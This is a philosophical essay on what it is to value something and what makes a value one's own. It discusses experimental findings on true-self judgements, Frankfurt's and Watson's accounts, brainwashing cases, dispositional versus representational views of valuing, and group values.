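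Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, repeated the study with 54 undergraduates, who each read one of the stories. They rated whether, "despite his conscious beliefs", Jim actually valued equality or discrimination, and what was drawing him towards it. On the scale, 1 meant "strongly agree" and 9 meant "strongly disagree", so lower averages show more agreement:

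| Statement | Jim drawn to equality | Jim drawn to discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| He values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

On a scale with a midpoint of 5, the students only mildly agreed that Jim valued equality, but they clearly disagreed that he valued discrimination. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant. The students gave his feelings and his beliefs almost the same ratings in both stories, so they seem to have understood that the two conflicts had the same structure.

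Knobe and Roedder concluded that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, explains that they treat it as one feature among several. The others include believing that the thing is good, being motivated to promote it, feeling guilty for failing to do so, and wanting to want it. No single feature is necessary or sufficient, but each counts toward valuing, so the moral feature can decide cases where the others conflict.

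Kauppinen accepts that people ascribe good values more readily than bad ones, but he doesn't accept that goodness is part of the concept of valuing. He thinks people try to interpret others as sensible and decent, so when a person's attitudes conflict, they fill in the story to fit that picture. They may imagine that the man in the racist culture has got to know people of other races and has seen that they matter as much as anyone. Kauppinen compares him to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck was taught this belief, while his wish to help fits with how he sees and feels about his friend.

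If readers fill in the stories like this, they are ascribing different psychological states to the two men, and "value" can still be a purely psychological word. Researchers could test this with longer stories that leave fewer details for readers to fill in. The difference should shrink if Kauppinen is right, but remain if goodness is part of the concept.

Newman and colleagues offer another explanation, that people believe everyone has a morally good "true self". Ratings of Jim's true self statistically accounted for part of the difference in what people said he valued, while ratings of his feelings and beliefs did not. In an earlier study, they described a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflicted with his considered beliefs. Liberals tended to place his belief in his true self if it was favourable to gay people but not if it was hostile, and conservatives did the opposite. So these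 judgments seem to depend on what the reader thinks is good.

Alternatively, people's moral views may distort how they read other minds in general, not just how they ascribe values. Gonnerman argued for this kind of explanation in 2008, after studying how people ascribe desires and moral beliefs. The students' ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories, which seems to count against it. But the stories stated his beliefs outright and described the pull he felt, which left little room for bias, and 54 students are too few to rule out a small effect.

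In a blog post, *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), Knobe uses the same idea to question a standard example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In a second version, she feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends take it. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self. Knobe concludes that people judged the first case as they did because heroin is bad, not because Sandra disapproved of her craving.

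These studies are about how people use words, and a philosopher can define "valuing" differently in a theory. But philosophers often defend their definitions with examples, and most of the usual examples of wanting without valuing involve something bad, such as drowning a baby, hitting an opponent or taking heroin. Readers may agree that the people in these examples don't value what they want partly because the readers themselves think it is bad.

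A fairer example involves a desire that is neither good nor bad. Suppose a man feels an urge to touch every lamp-post he passes, sees no point in it and wishes he could stop. Presumably most people would still say he doesn't value touching lamp-posts, so the difference between valuing and desiring doesn't depend on moral disapproval.

Knobe has a neutral example that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Sandra is now a student who longs to study one subject but, whenever she thinks about it, concludes that she ought to study another. She wants to stop longing for the first subject, but she stays up at night reading about it and writes about it in her journal. Knobe says most people locate her true self in the longing, not in her considered judgement, though he gives no figures.

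The man with the lamp-posts and the student both want to be rid of a harmless desire, so their disapproval can't explain why we judge them differently. His urge is unconnected to anything else he thinks or feels, while her desire keeps her reading late into the night and shapes what she notices and writes about, much as Huck's wish to help his friend fits with the rest of what he feels. If she values the subject she is trying to give up, it is probably because of these connections.

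## What makes a value the agent's own?

The woman whose parents raised her to despise idleness would say that her contempt for it isn't really hers. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gives the most influential account of what she might mean. Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own criticism of it.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as have a drink, a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Suppose a man wants to work but also wants to watch the football. If he wants his desire to work to be the one that moves him, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If he then turns on the match, he doesn't have the will he wants.

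A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a man might want to crave heroin out of curiosity, but not want to take it.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants to act on the wish to refrain. Frankfurt says that by siding with that wish, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving. That is why he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his, even though he feels it.

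The second addict is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions. He too may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may plan very cleverly how to get his next dose, but he never asks whether he wants his desire for the drug to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly some of the time.

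The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it. He couldn't stop if he wanted to, so Frankfurt says his will isn't free. But he takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and by wanting this he has made the desire his own.

If we apply this to values, the woman's contempt for idleness is not her own, while the lifeboat donor's concern for rescue is his own if he wants it to move him. The donor needn't have struggled or thought hard about it. Frankfurt says some people are moved by kindness whenever they want to be kind, without effort. He also allows that a person may form second-order volitions carelessly and for no moral reason, so people can own silly and wicked values as well as good ones.

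### Why should a higher desire speak for the agent?

The unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving is itself a desire he happens to have. If his craving becomes his own only when he endorses it through a second-order desire, what makes the second-order desire his own? If he must endorse it through a third-order desire, the same question arises about that one, and no desire is his unless he has infinitely many. If the second-order desire needs no endorsement, it is unclear why the craving needed any. This regress resembles the regress of ends, except that each step leads to an attitude about the previous one instead of to a further purpose.

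Watson objects that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about them too. An addict might want his desire to refrain to win, but also want to be the sort of reckless man who gives in. If he doesn't care which of these wishes prevails, he has four desires instead of two and still hasn't taken a side.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He admits that someone could obsessively refuse to identify with any desire until he had formed another about it, but he thinks people can stop without stopping arbitrarily. When a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. If we ask a man who wholly wants to be moved by his wish to work whether he wants to want that, he can say that the question doesn't arise. He can say this because he has decided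 that there is nothing further to ask, not because he is indifferent to the question.

Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, asks what the grounds for this decision are. Being too tired or unwilling to keep examining oneself doesn't give one's last desire any authority, just as refusing to listen to an opponent doesn't settle who won the argument. Watson adds that if decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are irrelevant, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as giving up the drug, without forming any desire about their desires.

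Frankfurt addresses tiredness with the example of a man adding up a restaurant bill. The man may stop because he is bored, or because he has checked the bill twice and sees no reason to check it again, and only the first is arbitrary. But the bill has a correct total, and it isn't clear what the addict could check his commitment against. If he checks it against what is worth doing, he has moved to Watson's view, and if against his other desires, we can ask why those should count.

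According to Sayre-McCord and Smith, Frankfurt later proposed instead that the person must be satisfied with the second-order desire, meaning that she has no higher-order aversion to it. This stops the regress, because the absence of an objection isn't another desire that needs endorsing. However, people can fail to object because they have never thought about the desire. A fourteen-year-old boy might want his wish to be popular to guide everything he does, simply because all his friends are like that, and he might have no objection at any level. As Sayre-McCord and Smith point out, an unchallenged higher-order desire can still be arbitrary or unconnected to the person's values.

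### Can judgement end the regress?

Watson thinks a person's actions are more truly her own when they come from her judgements about what makes a good life. He argues that these judgements need no further endorsement because a person can reject one of her values only on the basis of others. The woman rejects her contempt for idleness because she thinks rest is good for people, or that despising oneself is cruel. If she tried to reject all her values at once, she would have no point of view left from which to reject them.

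According to Piper, Watson only moves the regress from desires to values. His definition of values mentions a "defensible" life, but calling a life defensible doesn't make it so. Somebody might sincerely say that the best life is spent howling at the moon. We could ask that person for reasons, and then for reasons to accept those reasons.

This is a strong objection if Watson needs to show that a person's values are justified, but ownership may require less. Suppose the man howls every evening, thinks it is the best part of his life, and has turned down a promotion to keep his evenings free. He may be wrong about the worth of howling, but it would be strange to say that the value isn't his. Watson's reason for stopping also applies to him, since he could give up howling only because he thought something else mattered more.

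Piper's other objection does concern ownership. If reason and desire are independent sources of motivation, a person could identify with either. Watson assumes that she sides with her judgement. Piper replies that when someone acts on a desire that her reason condemns, the desire expresses who she is at that moment. If she keeps acting this way for long, we can say at most that she is divided.

Huckleberry Finn's sympathy stops him from turning in his friend, though he believes he ought to do it. Watson dismisses the married man's aversion to divorce as a leftover from his upbringing, but he can't easily dismiss Huck's belief in the same way, because Huck thinks it is correct. If judgement decides which values are Huck's own, his decency is an obstacle to them, yet many readers would say that his decency is the part of him that is most his own.

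Watson's later work can better accommodate Huck, who cares about his friend without endorsing what he does for him. Perring's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of Watson's collected essays, reports that Watson came to distinguish what a person cares about from what she endorses, and from motives that depend on neither caring nor endorsement. Frankfurt complained that Watson still gave evaluation too large a role, because people don't always need to assess their desires. Perring doubts that Watson held such an intellectual view of action.

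Piper also defends Frankfurt's idea, which Watson gave up, that people deciding what to do also ask about themselves. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that one reason for an action is that it fits the kind of person one hopes to be. A man deciding whether to report a colleague for stealing may well ask whether he wants to be someone who informs on his friends.

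Piper thinks that both theories, if true, should leave people paralysed by doubt, because they could always ask whether what they cared about was worth caring about, and nothing would ever settle the question. Charles Taylor, as Piper reads him, welcomes the lack of a final answer and thinks an authentic person never stops re-examining her choices. Piper instead takes most people's ability to act decisively as evidence against the theories, and proposes that norms of reason unify the self. But people might also act decisively because they rarely ask such questions, in which case their decisiveness doesn't show that the questions have answers.

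### Policies and stable traits

The policies Bratman describes, about whether to treat a desire as a source of reasons, help to stop the regress because their authority comes from their function. Suppose a recovering addict has a policy of giving his craving no weight. He has deleted his dealer's number, moved to another town and told his new friends not to lend him money. The policy connects what he did last year with what he plans for next year, while his craving comes and goes. That seems a good reason to say that the policy represents where he stands, and it doesn't depend on his having a further policy about this one.

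But a policy can organise a life that a person feels is not his own. A man might promise his dying father to keep the family shop open, then spend thirty years treating whatever the shop needs as a reason to act, while always thinking that keeping it open was pointless. Sayre-McCord and Smith's doubt about policies without a matching belief applies to him. They also object that Bratman puts almost no limits on what a person can have a policy of treating as a reason, although they think autonomy requires some.

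Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish what someone willingly owns from what is characteristic of her. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to drink, but the desire may be so central to who she is that it would be disingenuous of her to disown it. They think Frankfurt's hierarchy may well describe what she willingly owns, but they judge what is characteristic of her by how well an attitude survives new experience, information and reflection.

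They illustrate this with beliefs. A mother is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change it about her son. Her belief about him is therefore her own, even if she holds it out of wishful thinking.

By this test, the woman's contempt for idleness is her own if it survives everything she learns and thinks about it. She and her sister can both be right when she says it isn't what she stands for and her sister says it is just like her, because they are using "own" in different senses. The woman's sense is the relevant one if the question is whether a value must be free of anything alien to the agent, because her sister's sense counts as the woman's own whatever she can't get rid of.

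### Does it matter where a value came from?

Watson admitted in 1982 that neither Frankfurt's theory nor his own deals with brainwashing. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state conditions people to love the lives it has planned for them. Its citizens could have second-order volitions and always act on the desires they want to act on. They have no inner conflict about what they want, so their problem, if they have one, is different from the unwilling addict's.

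Suppose three women value thrift. Each thinks it is part of a good life, wants it to guide her, and has no objection to it at any level.

Anna's parents praised her for saving, but she also had an extravagant aunt, read whatever she liked, and argued with her parents about money throughout her teens. Beth grew up in a community that taught thrift, punished children who asked questions, and kept out anyone who lived differently. Clara was a cheerful spendthrift until last night, when a scientist secretly altered her brain.

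| What makes thrift her own | Anna | Beth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it to move her and has no higher objection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She judges it part of a good life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She has a policy that organises her life around it | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| She has been able to assess how she acquired it | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a history-based condition. Zhang explains that theories like Frankfurt's require only procedural independence, which a person has if her values can pass her own critical reflection. Critics such as Alfred Mele and Marina Oshana also require substantive independence, for which she must have had the chance to develop and use an ability to evaluate how she came by her values.

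Clara's case is the best argument for such a condition. Her old friends would say that someone had done something to her. It would be odd to reply that thrift was now her own value because she approved of it, since the operation that made her value thrift also made her approve of it.

Frankfurt seems willing to accept this result, at least about responsibility. In a footnote, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick different switches at the same moment and turn on a single light. Each is fully but not solely responsible for turning on the light.

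His defenders can also point out that Anna didn't choose her upbringing, and that her parents caused her thrift as surely as the scientist caused Clara's. If a value can't be someone's own when other people caused it, hardly anyone has values of their own. It doesn't help to say that Anna accepted thrift because it fitted values she already held, because we can then ask whether those values were her own. That starts another regress, which runs back to when she was a baby and had no values.

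Zhang's version of the condition avoids this regress because it requires an ability and an opportunity, not an unbroken series of choices. Anna saw other ways of living and could have given up thrift, as many children of thrifty parents do, but Beth never had that chance.

A history-based condition can still be too strict. Suppose that by a freak accident a woman exactly like Anna came into existence this morning, with the same attitudes and apparent memories. She has never had an opportunity to evaluate anything, yet it is hard to say why thrift wouldn't be her own value, since nobody planted it in her. One could weaken the condition so that a value fails to be someone's own only if something bypassed or suppressed her ability to assess it. Beth's and Clara's thrift would then still not count as their own, but the new woman's could.

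Later events seem to matter too. Imagine Clara finds out about the operation, thinks about it for a year, tries spending freely again and decides she prefers to save. Many people would say that thrift has become her own, unless they learned that the scientist had also made her unable to take any argument against thrift seriously. The same goes for Beth if she leaves her community at thirty and meets people who live differently.

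These changes suggest that much of what troubles us about a value's history is its effect on what a person can do now. If Clara can't reconsider thrift, that is a fact about her present state, which a theory like Frankfurt's could take into account. But that effect doesn't explain everything, because on her first morning Clara may be able to reconsider thrift, and it still doesn't seem to be hers.

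### Whose values do people find in the true self?

Philosophers test theories of ownership against reactions to cases like these. If people's reactions depend on whether they approve of the value, the cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Psychologists have studied this possibility by asking people about the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to imagine that someone unlike them in almost every way had changed, in ways that were morally good, bad or neutral. People then said whether each change reflected the person's true self or only his "surface self". They were more likely to see the true self in good changes than in bad ones. In another study, where the changes fitted either liberal or conservative values, people tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics.

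Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, using an analysis plan they had committed to in advance. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in people's answers that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors in the design. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

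| Effect on true-self judgements | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Moral direction of the change, choosing true or surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Moral direction of the change, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Match with the reader's own politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effect of moral direction was smaller than in the original study but still large. The effect of politics was far larger, perhaps partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else, whereas the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative. They also changed the rating scale and removed names and genders from the stories, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

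Lee and Feldman tested whether people might have been reporting what they took to be normal in their society. They found only weak links between perceived social norms and true-self judgements, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.21 in the study of good and bad changes, and between 0.10 and 0.30 in the political study.

Another suggestion is that belief in a good true self is a kind of vanity. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Origgi proposes that the belief protects people's reputations, and Deroy compares it to their tendency to overrate their own abilities. Strohminger replies that people see the same goodness in others. The studies support her, since they asked participants about a stranger unlike themselves.

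*Reply to decision letter #372*, a letter written during peer review of the replication, reports that people rated neutral changes as less reflective of the true self than either good or bad ones. This complicates the idea that people simply put good things in the true self and bad things outside it. A man who becomes cruel seems to reveal more about himself than one whose change has nothing to do with morality, though less than one who becomes kind.

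These results cast doubt on the unwilling addict as evidence for Frankfurt, since readers may find his craving alien partly because they think it is bad. Knobe's stories about Sandra and heroin, on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, supported the same conclusion. A reader who thinks idleness is shameful might likewise decide that the woman's contempt comes from her true self and that her objection to it is alien.

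It doesn't follow that a person's own values are the good ones. Liberal and conservative readers given the same facts about a man who becomes more conservative may disagree about whether the change reflects his true self. At least some of them must be responding to their own politics, unless "true self" means something different to each group. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust such judgements, including those that seem to support a theory.

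The participants also judged how a stranger had changed, which is different from judging which of two conflicting desires a person owns. Even a large effect leaves most of the variation in their answers unexplained. Some of that variation may come from the things that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman describe. Readers' approval should also matter less when the value is fairly neutral, such as thrift.

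### Acting from a value that isn't one's own

Zhang also applies the history-based condition to Jojo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. Jojo is the son of a brutal dictator. He admires his father, takes on his values and grows up to be like him. In Zhang's terms, Jojo values doing evil thickly, because he does it wholeheartedly, for the reasons that make him think it good, and because it is a large part of who he is.

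In Zhang's version, Jojo's father has also indoctrinated him and kept him isolated. Jojo never learned to notice conflicts among his values, and he doesn't know that other people live by different ones. This leaves him unable to evaluate how he came by his values, so Zhang concludes that they are not his own and that he is inauthentic when he acts on them.

Unlike the unwilling addict, who is at odds with what moves him, Jojo has no inner conflict. His actions express who he is, but the values they express aren't his own. Zhang thinks we need the idea of thick valuing to describe this gap. Peter, for whom ice cream sandwiches are only a treat, acts neither authentically nor inauthentically when he eats one.

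That seems to overlook manipulation. Suppose a hypnotist hired by an ice cream company had secretly given Peter his taste for the sandwiches. The taste would be no more a part of who he is than in the original case, but if he found out, he might reasonably complain that it wasn't really his. Manipulation can make even a minor value alien, although this matters much less than in Jojo's case.

The experiments suggest another check, which is to consider a cousin of Jojo's whose gentle parents raised him on a remote island to be kind. The cousin has never noticed a conflict among his values or heard of anyone who lived differently, so he is as unable as Jojo to evaluate how he came by his values. By Zhang's condition, his kindness isn't his own either. Many people would hesitate to say so, perhaps partly because people tend to find good things in the true self.

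Zhang could accept that the cousins are alike. But Zhang also says, borrowing Wolf's phrase, that indoctrination can keep people like Jojo from reaching "the True and the Good". The cousin has arguably reached at least some of the good, by luck. If that makes his kindness his own, ownership depends partly on whether a value is correct, not only on whether the person could have questioned it. Wolf was mainly concerned with responsibility. As Perring explains, she thinks a person deserves blame only if he can understand what is wrong with his action, while Frankfurt and Watson consider whether the action expresses his real self. Watson regards the two approaches as complementary, so one could excuse Jojo because he can't see that cruelty is wrong, and leave open whether his values are his own.

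Zhang allows that even a thoroughly indoctrinated person may keep some ability to evaluate his values. Suppose Jojo has a little of this ability, and at thirty he spends several years abroad. He learns to notice contradictions in what he believes, makes friends with people who are horrified by his father, and understands their arguments. If he then reconsiders his father's values and still goes home to rule as his father did, he has had the opportunity to escape them that Zhang says he lacked, and his cruelty is much more plausibly his own.

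## Are values states inside an agent or patterns in what it does?

Suppose the lifeboat donor also reads every report of a rescue, worries on stormy nights and would be sorry to stop giving. This may be enough for him to value rescue at sea, or he may also need a mental state that represents it as valuable. Jahn and Beck (2023) argue in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* that philosophers have mostly overlooked this question and sometimes talk past one another as a result.

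### Two accounts of valuing

On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, to value something is to have enough of the dispositions to act, feel and deliberate that are characteristic of valuing it. A disposition is a tendency that shows only in certain conditions, as sugar's solubility shows only in water. For example, a man who values his relationship with his partner might turn down a job abroad for her sake, feel upset when she fails an exam, and give her needs special weight in his decisions.

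He doesn't need to have all these dispositions, or to have them perfectly. But if he hardly ever considered her needs, he would not value the relationship. A surface theorist could also deny that he values it if he did and considered everything he should but never felt anything.

On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state could be a kind of belief or desire. It normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence that someone values a thing, but they aren't the valuing itself.

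Most philosophers' definitions of valuing could fit either account. Smith defines it in terms of a belief that one has a reason, which sounds like an inner representation, but some philosophers think that believing something is only a matter of having certain dispositions. Scheffler's definition lists a belief alongside emotional and deliberative tendencies, but he says that readers who find the belief redundant can drop it.

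### Barak's depression

Jahn and Beck use the example of Barak, who at first is a devoted partner to Abby. Then his work goes badly, he loses touch with his friends and his health gets worse. He begins to forget what Abby needs and to care less about her successes and disappointments. When they talk about it, he tells her he still values their partnership. Later he becomes severely depressed and loses nearly all the dispositions he once had, but he would still sincerely say he values the partnership.

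| Stage | Surface account | Layer account |
|---|---|---|
| Before his troubles | He values the partnership, because he has the dispositions | He values it, and his dispositions are evidence of this |
| When they talk | Unclear, because he has lost some of the dispositions | He probably values it |
| Severe depression | He doesn't value it | He may well value it, and what he says is evidence of this |

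Sincere statements aren't conclusive evidence. Barak might be unable to bear the thought that he doesn't value the partnership, and so say that he does. A layer theorist can allow for this, since on that view the statement is only a sign of the mental state, but then it is hard to know how to check whether Barak is right while he is depressed.

A surface theorist might instead say that depression only masks Barak's dispositions. If a drug cured him and all his old concern for Abby returned the same day, it would be natural to say that he had never lost it. Jahn and Beck answer by distinguishing a disposition to give Abby's needs special weight from a disposition to do so when not depressed. Barak has only the second, and they think valuing the partnership requires the first. They concede that surface theorists could disagree, but point out that the example doesn't have to involve depression.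 Barak might simply be so worn down by life that he has few of the dispositions left.

Their answer seems too quick, because any surface theorist has to ignore some conditions when judging what a person values. A man who is asleep gives nobody's needs any weight, but he still values his partner. Depression might be like sleep, especially if it lasts only a month. If Barak were indifferent to Abby for ten years, it would be more natural to say that this was what he was now like. The surface account gives no exact point at which he stops valuing the partnership, which may be an advantage, since most people would find it hard to name one.

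### Schwitzgebel's dispositional account

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a surface account in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024). Behaviourists held that to want something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to feel and think. If he wants his daughter to do well at school, he tends to encourage her, feel disappointed when she fails, and reject plans that would require her to drop out. These tendencies hold only other things being equal. He won't encourage her to do her homework if the house is on fire, and he could presumably treat at least some cases of depression as similar exceptions.

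He compares desires with personality traits. An extravert is just the sort of person who enjoys parties, makes friends easily and so on, and we can call someone an extravert without finding an extraversion module in their brain. Similarly, there may be some inner representation behind a desire, but the desire doesn't consist in it. If aliens with quite different minds had the right dispositions, they would have desires too.

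Schwitzgebel thinks desiring and valuing differ about as little as being brave and being courageous. "Valuing" suggests something longer-lasting that the person endorses, but the dispositions largely overlap. He describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour, Ethan, who had an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year university. If Ethan lived his whole life with these priorities, it would make little difference whether we said he wanted the truck more than a university education, valued it more, or thought it more important.

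This fits Ethan better than it fits Watson's mother, whose urge to drown her baby has almost nothing in common with valuing. But Schwitzgebel can explain her case. He calls a feeling unconnected to other dispositions a "wraith" of a desire. Her urge may be one, since she makes no plans to act on it and is horrified by it.

He also thinks that people can be partway between having a desire and lacking it. For example, a dieter longs for a slice of chocolate cake, tells himself he shouldn't eat it and looks away. We could say that the dieter has two conflicting desires, or that he has a mixture of dispositions, like someone who is outgoing at work and shy at parties.

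If desires are patterns of this kind, it makes no sense to ask exactly how many a person has. The same would apply to terminal values, though we could still test whether a person valued a particular thing for its own sake.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply to Schwitzgebel in *Against dispositionalism* that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. They expect other attitudes to work similarly.

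Jahn and Beck illustrate the dispute with a teacher who sincerely says that girls and boys can be equally good at maths, but keeps overestimating the boys and underestimating the girls. Schwitzgebel would say she partly believes in equality and partly doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say she has two representations, one she uses when she thinks about the question and another that guides how she treats her pupils. Their explanation goes deeper, but it depends on her mind having two systems that work like this, and dispositionalists doubt that the evidence supports this claim.

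A representationalist can also object that similar behaviour can have different causes. Two women might visit their aunt every Sunday, one out of affection and the other in the hope of an inheritance. But surface theorists can tell them apart, because only the affectionate one would keep visiting if the aunt left everything to charity, and only she misses the aunt when the aunt is away. They can distinguish the miser from the saver in the same way.

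The objection is stronger if two agents would act, feel and think alike in every possible situation but have different inner workings. A psychologist might need to know about those workings to explain how each agent came to value something, but it doesn't follow that only one of them values it. Similarly, sugar dissolves because of its molecular structure, but a substance with a different structure that dissolves as easily is just as soluble.

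Jahn and Beck think the choice between the accounts depends on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. The layer account could provide deeper explanations of behaviour. The surface account helps us predict what people will do, and it encourages them to examine how they live instead of trusting what they say about themselves. However, someone who adopts the surface account because he thinks he values self-examination might apply it to himself and discover that he only says he values it. He would then lose his reason for adopting the account. Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts, and they leave open whether each might be right for some purposes.

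### Are there true preferences beneath mistaken choices?

Economists usually measure people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer. This works only if their preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should prefer tea to cocoa, and reordering the menu shouldn't change her preferences. Real preferences are often inconsistent in these ways. Behavioural welfare economists therefore try to "purify" them by removing the effects of mistakes, and assume that the result shows what people really value.

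Jahn and Beck discuss a 2016 critique of this method by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who argued that the method assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences a "psychological shell" distorts before they affect behaviour. They also argued that psychology does not support this picture. Thoma replied in 2021 that economists need only assume that people form preferences from more basic desires. In Thoma's view, when those desires are too vague to produce a single ranking, context can affect what people choose, and economists should accept that there is no complete ranking.

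According to Jahn and Beck, both sides assume the layer account. In the inner-agent view, one part of the mind produces the agent's preferences and another part distorts them. In Thoma's view, the mind combines desires into preferences. The inner agent's preferences and Thoma's desires must therefore both be states inside the person. Even if there were an inner rational agent, a surface theorist would see no reason to care what it wanted.

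Jahn and Beck suggest that economists could purify preferences without looking for anything hidden. They build on Hausman's proposal to ask what people would value if they were more coherent. Suppose a woman worries about being poor in old age, budgets carefully and is ashamed of having no savings, but never fills in the form to join her company's pension scheme. Most of her dispositions are those of someone who values saving, so an economist could treat her failure to join as the mistake.

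If she also loved spending and rarely thought about old age, her dispositions might not favour either choice. The economist would then have no basis for calling either one a mistake. A layer theorist could still hope that she had an underlying true preference, but would have to explain how anyone could discover it.

### Can someone keep a value in a notebook?

On the layer account, valuing is a state inside the agent, but part of an agent might lie outside its body. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched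 her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find what he needs in it, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They apply the argument mainly to beliefs, but suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might even hold some of the customer's desires.

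A written commitment may be a better example of a value. Suppose Otto decides that his elderly neighbour matters to him and writes in his notebook that he should visit the man every Thursday, because he is lonely and deserves company. By the next Thursday Otto has forgotten the decision, but he reads the entry, agrees with it at once and visits.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a layer theorist can say that the entry is the state that represents the neighbour as mattering. Most written commitments wouldn't qualify. A New Year's resolution that someone never reads doesn't guide what he does, and someone who finds his old diary may disagree with what it says.

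On the surface account, how Otto responds to his neighbour matters more than where he keeps the record. With the notebook in his pocket, he acts and deliberates like someone who values the man. But he should also tend to feel things like worry when the neighbour doesn't answer the door. If he visits just because it is on the list, as he would go to the dentist, the notebook contains a plan but he doesn't value his neighbour.

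In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler objects that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only by giving him a thought when he reads it. If he misread his own handwriting, he would go wherever he thought the notebook told him to go. She also imagines that Otto shares the notebook with his twin, Ingo, who has the same disease, and that each trusts whatever the other writes. The two would then share beliefs, and Otto would have no better access to his own beliefs than Ingo had.

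Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook and his stored memories have the same status, but argues that neither is strictly part of his mind, which consists only of his current thoughts, desires and sensations. Other states count as mental only because they can become current or influence those that are.

This fits values badly, because people are seldom thinking about most of what they value. A mother absorbed in a crossword still values her son. Gertler can say that the mother values him in a derivative sense, but Otto could value his neighbour in the same sense. Gertler's argument gives us no reason to distinguish the two cases by what is inside or outside the body.

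### Can a group value something that none of its members value?

A committee's minutes can guide what it does, much as Otto's notebook guides him. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that some groups can reach conclusions that all their members reject. He imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they could bear the loss of pay.

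| | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the last question, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If they vote on each of the other questions and apply their rule to the results, they give it up. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its conclusions consistent and risk overruling its members. The problem can also arise over time, when a group's earlier decisions imply an answer to a new question that most members would reject. Pettit thinks groups that choose consistency have minds of their own.

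Although no worker supports the decision, they may all value safety, so this example doesn't show a value that nobody holds. Suppose instead that a trust's charter commits it to preserving, for its own sake, any building that is beautiful, historically important and structurally sound. Its three trustees vote on whether an old barn meets each test. As with the workers, each trustee thinks the barn fails a different test, but a majority thinks it passes each one, so the trust adopts it. For the next twenty years, the trust raises money for the barn, opposes a road that would destroy it and sets aside part of every budget for repairs, though no trustee thinks the barn is worth preserving.

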